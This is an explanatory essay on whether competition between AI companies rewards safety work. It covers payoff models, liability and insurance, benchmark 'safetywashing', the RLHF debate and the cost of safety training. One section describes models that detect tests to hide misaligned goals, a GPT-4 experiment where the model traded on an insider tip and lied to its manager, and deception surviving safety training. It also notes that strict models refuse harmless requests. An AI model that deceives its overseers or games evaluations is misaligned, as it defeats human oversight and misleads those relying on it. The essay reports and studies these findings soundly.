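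Gan, like Armstrong, finds that the risk rises with the number of competitors. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan also finds that requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster. Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow anybody down. The accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

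The labs in this model earn nothing from customers along the way, and they can't choose how much to spend on safety. Since they can't win business by being safer, the results aren't evidence against the claim that real companies can.

### When careful development pays

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, asked what would make careful development profitable. They started from an ideal market in which customers know how safe each product is and pay more for the safer one. A company that sells a dangerous product loses its reputation, gets sued or brings regulation on itself. In that market, a company that looks far enough ahead will choose to be careful.

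AI falls short of these conditions in several ways. Customers can't inspect a neural network any more than they can inspect the software that flies an airliner. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if its customers care a great deal about it.

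Liability works poorly for harms that are widely spread or very large. If AI gradually makes people trust what they read online less, a court can't easily assign that loss to one company. If an accident is enormous, the damages may exceed everything the company owns. A company worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage.

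Regulators could fill some of the gaps, but they need to understand the technology in detail and may move too slowly. Companies can also relocate to a country with weaker rules. Askell and colleagues worried most about a sudden leap in capability, which could put one company years ahead before customers or courts had time to respond.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers have together made them bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level most people find acceptable. Six years later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) drew the same comparison and still found little or no approval process for most uses of AI.

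The 2019 paper was deliberately pessimistic. It assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledged that this might be false. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that is worth more than a head start, companies have much less reason to rush.

They also wrote down the choice facing a company that can be careful or careless. Let $a$ be what it gets if both it and its rival are careful, $b$ if it is careful alone, $c$ if it is careless alone and $d$ if both are careless. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability $p$, being careful pays when

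$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

Raising $a$ or $b$, or lowering $c$ or $d$, makes care more attractive. More trust in the rival (a higher $p$) usually helps too. According to the race-to-the-top argument, customers already change these payoffs by rewarding the careful company and leaving the careless one.

### An invented game with two labs

An invented example shows how strongly customers would have to reward a safeguard for labs to adopt it. Two labs sell similar models, and each can adopt a safeguard that costs 2. If only one lab adopts it, that lab takes customers worth $k$ from the other. If both adopt it, no customers switch and each lab loses the 2 it spent. The first number in each pair below is lab A's payoff and the second is lab B's.

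| | $k = 3$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only lab A adopts | +1, −3 | −1, −1 |
| Both adopt | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

The first case is $k = 3$. If lab B doesn't adopt the safeguard, lab A gets 1 by adopting it and 0 by not adopting it. If lab B does adopt it, lab A loses 2 by adopting it too and 3 by not adopting it. Lab A does better by adopting either way, and lab B faces the same choice, so both adopt the safeguard.

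Both labs are then worse off than when they started. Askell and colleagues describe price wars similarly, as a trap for the companies that is mostly good for their customers. The labs would gain by agreeing not to compete on the safeguard, so a race to the top depends on rivals being unable to make such an agreement.

With $k = 1$ the choice reverses. Adopting alone costs lab A 2 and brings in 1. If lab B has adopted, matching it costs 2 and saves only 1. So neither lab adopts, even if each lab's safeguard would spare outsiders a harm of 10. The outsiders would pay 2 to avoid losing 10, but they aren't customers and have no way to pay.

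With these payoffs, $p$ cancels out of Askell and colleagues' inequality, leaving $k > 2$. A lab adopts the safeguard when the customers at stake are worth more than its cost, whatever the lab expects its rival to do.

The value of $k$ can also be negative, because customers may leave a lab whose safeguard makes its model slower or makes it refuse harmless requests. With $k = -1$, a lab that adopts the safeguard alone loses 3 and its rival gains 1. Armstrong and colleagues described this race, in which safety reduces a team's chances of winning.

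So the same two labs can race to the top on one safeguard and to the bottom on another at the same time. For a bank's assistant that reads customers' documents, resistance to prompt injection might have a high $k$. A test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen probably has a $k$ close to zero, because few banks would switch labs over it. Cost matters as much as $k$. If engineers cut the cost of the safeguard from 2 to 0.5, both labs adopt it at $k = 1$, even if customers' preferences don't change. Cheaper methods are therefore valuable even when they don't bring the alignment tax below zero.

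Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a fuller economic model of where something like $k$ might come from. For example, several travel agencies might use a chatbot built on one provider's language model. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and reputation, so it will spend money to make such accidents rarer. A safer agency has lower costs and takes customers from the others, which benefits that agency but not the agencies as a group. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer moderately similar services, a cut in accident costs can be worth 2.3 times as much to one agency as to the industry.

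That supports the race-to-the-top argument, but less so for the company that makes the underlying model. Its safety training saves every agency money, but it recovers only part of those savings through the fees it can negotiate, so it may spend too little on safety. Stronger competition can also reduce safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to spend.

Tsoy assumes that extra safety investment never makes a model less useful, provided developers balance the two properly during training, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down. Each assumption largely determines the conclusion that follows. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and customers' own accident costs are the least reliable guide to those risks.

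### Raising the private benefit

Defenders of the race to the top can reply that customers are only one source of reward. In the invented game, a lab facing $k = 1$ needs just over 1 in extra benefit to make the safeguard worth its cost. If a court would make the lab pay 15% of the harm to outsiders, the safeguard would save it another 1.5. That is enough for both labs to adopt it, so liability can change what they do without covering all of the damage.

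Liability has to fall on companies that can pay. Insurance is one way to ensure this, and an insurer with its own money at risk can inspect a developer, charge it more for bad practices or refuse to cover it. But a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's pressure outweighs this problem.

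Trout thinks insurers can add relatively little for product accidents and small risks, because the market already punishes careless companies. They could do much more about catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, where market discipline is weak. But Trout doesn't expect suitable cover to appear without government action, and proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is a reason for some caution about a proposal to make insurance compulsory, though the company did not fund the research.

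*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a mutual partly because it could fund safety research that helps the whole industry, which each company would otherwise prefer to leave to its rivals. The paper also describes a rule under which the rest of the industry would pay whatever a bankrupt developer couldn't, which would give every company a financial interest in its competitors' safeguards.

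This depends on insurers knowing which safeguards work. Even in the older business of cyber insurance, insurers have struggled to identify which security controls reduce risk the most, despite sending customers increasingly detailed questionnaires, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). Insurers that can't identify effective safeguards may reward companies for paperwork that doesn't reduce risk.

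Reputation can help too, but companies share some of it. Trout compares a future AI disaster to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant that damaged the whole industry's standing. A careless developer's accident would also hurt careful developers, so part of the benefit of a company's caution goes to its competitors. The nuclear industry has a body that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider it more successful than a similar scheme among chemical companies. They suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

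The evidence from individual companies' reputations is mixed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks. But many people rewarded Anthropic, at least by downloading its app, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts. The same article reports that Anthropic had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, so public goodwill evidently didn't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals.

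Staff may be a steadier influence. To simplify their analysis, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit, but they found this implausible because people who run or work for companies care about what their products do. They thought such motives would almost always favour more care. In the invented game, a lab facing $k = 1$ would adopt the safeguard if its researchers would otherwise leave and replacing them would cost more than 1. Pressure from staff could lead a lab to run a pathogen test that no customer has asked about. That pressure is weaker if every other lab has also skipped the test, because the researchers then have nowhere better to go.

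## The case that markets reward the wrong safety work

If resistance to prompt injection wins customers, competition should get labs to work on it. Some critics accept this but still think the market misdirects safety work. One objection is that companies neglect research their customers don't need. Another is that safety work which improves the product also brings dangerous systems closer. A third is that when safety is profitable, outsiders can't tell a committed company from a shrewd one. A lab could avoid one of these problems and still have the others. For example, it could fund all the right research while speeding up a technology it can't yet control.

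### What companies choose to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

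| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

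They also asked whether research in each area would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its models more useful. Work on human feedback can do all three, and it had the most papers. They expected three areas to stay neglected.

Companies may have little commercial incentive to pursue three kinds of safety research. The first uses model organisms, which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous so that they can test safety methods on them, much as biologists test drugs on mice. A company that publishes such a study may alarm the public, encourage regulation and leave evidence that it knew about a danger. The second studies interactions between AI systems. If two companies' systems cause harm together, people may not know which company to blame, so neither has much reputation at stake. The third is safety by design, the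 search for alternatives to today's deep learning that researchers could prove safe. This search may take many years and produce less capable systems.

Research on power-seeking can even lead to methods that make the product worse. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue goals persistently, and these are the tendencies that worry safety researchers. Suppressing these tendencies might make the system less able to manage the supply chain.

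This count leaves out unpublished work. Companies have a reason to keep commercially useful safety methods from their rivals, so their real spending may favour commercially useful work even more than the table shows. But the search's title keywords and first-author rule also excluded some of DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems.

Nearly a quarter of the papers were on interpretability, although Amodei says it had no commercial use for years. Anthropic wrote most of these, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered research on model organisms. But an area that depends on one company's values could lose its funding if that company changes.

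*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count, covering 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety in general.

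The companies did study different problems from the universities. Papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies made up 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. For misinformation and phishing, the figures were 0.5% and 1.5%. Customers complain about inaccuracy, whereas misinformation and phishing mostly harm other people, so the critics would predict this pattern. But the evidence is thin, because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and the companies published only eight of the papers on misinformation.

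Companies may also neglect harms to their own customers if the customers enjoy what is harming them. Strauss and colleagues found six company papers on persuasion, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and similar behaviour, but none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) also argues that the field overlooks addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to AI.

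Critics disagree, however, about which safety work is neglected. Delaney and colleagues worry about large-scale accidents and misuse. Strauss and colleagues think companies already pay too much attention to speculative catastrophes, and they blame the neglect on a preoccupation with existential risk as well as on commercial incentives.

Governments, charities and universities could fund what companies neglect, and Delaney and colleagues made their count partly to help these funders decide where to spend. Outside funding could work well for research on model organisms, because researchers can use small models. It would work less well for research on harms from products already in use, because the companies hold the records of what users do. Outsiders who invent a safety method also have to get every developer to use it, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the adoption problem.

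### Safety scores that track capability

Companies also choose which safety results to advertise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better safety score means a safer model or just a more capable one. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they looked for the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. If $B$ is the table of scores and $PC_1$ the list of weights, model $i$ has

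$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

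| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers like those people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −0.31 |
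| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they didn't behave better in the text games, and they were more sycophantic. They also knew more about biological weapons, which is almost inevitable because that knowledge is part of knowing more biology.

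A company can mislead people this way without inventing any numbers. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to reveal bias and includes, for comparison, questions whose text gives the correct answer. Scores on the clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77. Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a safety result, according to Ren and colleagues.

Safety training may be useful despite these correlations. A test that mostly ranks different models by capability may still show whether a particular method improved a particular model. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would raise capability and safety scores together. A high correlation is good for customers, because models will probably improve on that measure whether or not anyone works on it. But the developer then can't count the improvement as a benefit of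 its safety work, and safety researchers would do better to work on problems that remain as models grow.

Later studies suggest a different problem with safety scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. After adjusting for general knowledge, it detected no link between scores on the three most widely run benchmarks and success at ordinary agent tasks. But those three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On another measure, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models that attempted to tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

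*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. Models that strictly refused harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and their strictness barely predicted their TruthfulQA scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests of the same concept ranked models consistently, while safety tests of the same concept did not. This may be because safety concepts have several parts, not because the tests are bad. Either way, a company can advertise the safety test on which its model scores highest, and buyers can't infer much from that score about how the model does on other safety tests.

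### Does useful safety work speed up AI?

The second objection applies most strongly to the safety work that improves the product most. A more useful model attracts users and investment, which may speed up the development of dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. RLHF is the main test case, because safety researchers helped develop it and it made chatbots easier to sell.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, defended the work in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that people can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that many of the more ambitious methods use the same components as RLHF. When he began, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical.

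He also thought that RLHF had done little to speed AI up, because other people would have developed it eventually and imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. In his view, avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models already were, and progress would have come more suddenly once people found out. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

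Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments, citing OpenAI's recent release of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, was built for conversation and surprised people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a version trained instead on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect.

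Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the damage was greater, because more of this money would go directly towards building human-level AI, and because there was some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These are all guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of RLHF alone is smaller.

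The commenters did have some evidence. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor with RLHF. Christiano thought comparisons between the two showed a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the training data. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users. He thought Microsoft had used imitation and that this made the chatbot "economically unviable" compared with ChatGPT. If so, RLHF mattered a great deal commercially, but he was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

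Another commenter argued that if others would have done the RLHF research anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if others wouldn't have, the safety researchers sped AI up. Christiano answered that it matters whether something happens sooner or in a different way, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits.

People who make the race-to-the-top argument have a harder position to defend than Christiano did. He could say that RLHF had little effect on revenue, but AE Studio's case for a negative alignment tax depends on RLHF having made models much more valuable. They can still borrow his point that RLHF makes models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. Christiano compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. His point about abilities is fair, but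 it doesn't address the investment that useful models attract.

Some critics go further and call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Several of the founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before starting the company. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible, but not to release them immediately. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some of his colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. In January 2020 he and other future founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The critics say the paper showed competitors where to spend their money.

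Amodei's group believed that other companies would soon have built such models anyway. Hao doubts this, because Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing for one giant model and reconsidered only after ChatGPT alarmed them. But Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Alec Radford had built the first GPT at OpenAI. Neither Radford nor the Google researchers were working on alignment, as a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted. Other leaders at OpenAI also wanted to scale up. Amodei's group probably did speed AI up, but nobody can say with confidence whether it was by months or years.

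The founders' safety reason for scaling up was that RLHF needed a stronger model. That reason is not conclusive, because an ambitious company with no interest in safety would also have wanted a much larger model.

### When safety is good for business

Suppose half of all developers are committed to safety and the other half care only about profit. Both kinds will adopt a safeguard that makes money, so an outsider who sees a developer adopt one learns nothing about its motives. Suppose another safeguard loses money, and 60% of the committed developers would adopt it but only 10% of the others. An outsider who sees a developer adopt it can raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is committed from 50% to about 86%. As safety becomes more profitable, outsiders can therefore infer less from a developer's safety record about what it will do when safety is expensive.

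The technology analyst Ben Thompson examined Anthropic's motives in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a 2026 Stratechery article. The US government had by then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and the company had disabled both for everyone. Thompson accepted that Mythos might well be as dangerous as Anthropic said and that its cautious release was justified. He focused on how often the company's safety reasons supported decisions that also helped its business.

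With Fable, Anthropic started keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. But records of real use are among the most valuable material for improving a model, and Thompson noted that Anthropic had taken no steps to rule out training on them later, such as storing them with another company.

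Anthropic planned to make Fable secretly less helpful to people developing frontier language models. It said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, but the restriction would also hold back its competitors. After the launch, Anthropic dropped the secrecy and said Fable would pass requests for help with this work to an older model.

Thompson expects the same pattern in how Anthropic sells its models. He thinks leading developers need to own the software people use every day, because cheap open-weight models will push prices down if customers can easily swap models. He predicts that Anthropic will replace other companies' software with its own, restrict those companies' direct access to its models, and cite safety as the reason.

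He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that only they take the dangers seriously enough, and that this belief helps the company recruit researchers and keep them united. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. This sincerity worries him more than cynicism would, because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost anything.

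Thompson's examples are suggestive, but a safety reason can be true even if it also serves the company's commercial interests. Keeping data for 30 days probably does help a company catch attackers who spread their requests over several conversations. One test is whether the company would accept an arrangement that kept the safety benefit but removed the commercial one, such as storing the data with a third party. A company that refused without a good explanation would deserve more suspicion.

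A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve this and harming startups in the process. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply answers the concern about startups well but is less complete about large rivals, which may find it more expensive than Anthropic does to comply with rules that resemble its existing practices.

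Companies can also capture regulators through technical details. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may prefer to develop safety evaluations themselves to shape what regulators later require. The resulting tests could look rigorous but be easy to pass. Still, the order against Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had captured the federal government. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without being jailbroken.

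Outsiders can judge a company by what it does without knowing its motives, and whether it keeps a safety commitment once that becomes expensive matters more to the public than why it made the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, in the hope that public comparison will push them to improve. Anthropic came first in the summer edition with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

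### Failures that customers would not see

Suppose one model does what its developer wants, and another has a different goal but has learned that developers retrain models that misbehave in tests. If the deceptive model can recognize tests, both models will pass them and sell equally well until the deceptive one can pursue its own goal without being retrained.

Delaney and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen diesel cars that produced less pollution during official tests than on the road. Drivers had no reason to complain, because the cars ran well and other people breathed the fumes. Similarly, commercial pressure can remove the failures that customers notice and leave the others in place. A chatbot that threatens its users, as Sydney did, will lose business until somebody fixes it, but a model that hides its failures creates no such pressure.

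RLHF could make this worse, because people sometimes approve of an answer that only looks good. Researchers have already produced deceptive behaviour in experiments. Delaney and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader told to make money legally, traded on an insider tip and then gave its manager a false explanation. In another, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. These situations were artificial, so they don't show that ordinary training produces models with hidden goals. But the second experiment suggests that standard safety training might not remove such goals if they did arise.

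Christiano responded to the complaint that RLHF covers up problems by pointing out that researchers can still deliberately study failures. They can train models without RLHF, or give a model a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results. He also argued that refusing to use RLHF wouldn't force anyone to find a deeper solution, because developers who ran into problems it could fix would adopt it later. He considered it an open question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, and thought the existing arguments couldn't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%. But he rejected the assumption that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

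Anthropic's answer is its "alignment science", in which researchers don't take a model's good behaviour at face value. Delaney and colleagues think it is plausible but far from proven that interpretability could one day reveal a model's goals directly.

The market might eventually pay for some of these checks. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its code for hidden flaws. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up this work if outside researchers showed it was promising, because it could let companies deploy models they don't fully trust. But customers would have to suspect a model before they paid extra to have it monitored, and they would have no reason to suspect one that deceived them well.

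## Does safety training make models more or less capable?

The race-to-the-top argument begins with the claim that safety work improves the product. Researchers can check this for safety training by testing a model's capability with and without it. Their results range from a loss of 39 percentage points on reasoning tests to a gain of seven points in software engineering.

### The first measurements

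In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3 by showing people the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

But the training also lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data, so that the model kept training to predict ordinary text while it learned to produce answers its raters preferred. The model trained on this mix beat GPT-3 at choosing a plausible ending for a story, but still did worse than GPT-3 in reading comprehension and translation.

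InstructGPT was therefore more capable in use but less capable on some benchmarks. A company selling a chatbot would accept that tradeoff, but a customer who used GPT-3 to translate French might not.

Anthropic's researchers found that how much capability a model lost depended on its size. In 2021 they gave models a long prompt with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt helped large models more than small ones and didn't make the large ones worse at other tasks. In their 2022 RLHF experiments, small models did much worse on many tests after training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and as well as before when it did.

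That last detail suggests that RLHF added little to the large models' existing knowledge but made it easier to use. Customers rarely give examples before asking a question, so they would still notice the improvement.

### Refusals in another model's words

Developers later trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and the alignment tax became a serious problem again. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported that safety training made these reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning. One of their training sets, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal.

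In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal and two other sets of safety examples. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows its scores after training on the original examples and on rewritten versions of them.

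| Training examples | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

After training on the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. That would make it too poor at mathematics to sell as a reasoning model, even if it refused reliably.

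Xie and colleagues suspect that the damage came from the way the examples were worded. Developers usually take safety examples from another, stronger model or from human writers. Training then adjusts the model to make each word of each example more probable, and the penalty it tries to reduce is

$$-\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word. A word that the model would have chosen 90% of the time adds about 0.1 to the penalty, while a word it would have chosen 1% of the time adds 4.6. An example in an unfamiliar style is full of improbable words, so it forces large changes to the network. The model also uses that network for mathematics.

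The fix is to have the model restate each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words, so that it trains on text that resembles its own writing. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or that comment on the task instead of doing it, and in those cases the original example stays.

In further experiments, adding more of the original examples moved the model further from its starting point and worsened its reasoning, while rewriting a larger share of them had the opposite effects. This supports the explanation, but rewriting may also change the reasoning's length or content. DirectRefusal's very short reasoning could have taught the model to stop thinking early, regardless of who wrote it.

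Even with rewriting, the model scored between 9 and 16 points below its original reasoning score. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to get the model to refuse effectively. They think it could already recognize harmful requests and the examples only prompted it to refuse them. If so, much of the ordinary safety training was damaging the model's reasoning without making it much safer.

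Improving a model's reasoning can also make it less safe. The chat model underlying s1.1-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, responded safely to 82.8% of the same harmful requests, more than twice as many as s1.1-7B. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the network. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

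A developer may therefore have to pay for safety training again each time it improves a model's reasoning. Latif and colleagues offer a cheap way to repeat the training. They make 30 slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy on how well it refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones, and move the model towards the better copies while keeping it close to its original weights. With only 30 training prompts, this reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's unsafe output and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics. However, the same AI model judged the answers in both training and testing, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

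### Changing the training step

Another repair leaves the examples alone and changes how the model learns from them. At each training step, a calculation gives the direction in which to move the network's weights. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* first finds the directions that affect general abilities, using a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes from each safety update whatever lies along those directions:

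$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^\top g)$$

Here $g$ is the safety update and $U$ holds the protected directions. Suppose an update is $(3, 4)$ and only the first number affects helpfulness. The method changes the update to $(0, 4)$, so the model learns a little less about safety in that step but keeps its helpfulness, as long as the step is small.

The researchers trained two open chat models this way, each on 10,000 safety examples in two stages. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, IFEval whether it follows instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU its general knowledge.

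| Model and test | Before | Standard safety training | With protected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Standard safety training barely affected the models' knowledge but made them much worse at following instructions. Since instruction following is part of product safety, the training made the models safer in one way and less safe in another. A bank that wanted its assistant to obey the bank's rules would have been worse off with the version that refused harmful requests more often.

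Protecting the directions recovered nearly all of the loss on Qwen and a little over half on Llama. The paper also reports an "average gain" that rises from 34% to 43% on Qwen, but this figure combines safety and capability tests, so it can be large even when capabilities decline. Qwen had the 34% gain after standard training, even though its IFEval score had fallen by 12 points. The researchers advise reading the individual scores.

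The method also makes training take longer. In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, and the protected version took 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with general data mixed in, an approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT, took 4 hours 5 minutes. In Leike's terms, these methods reduce the performance tax but increase the development tax.

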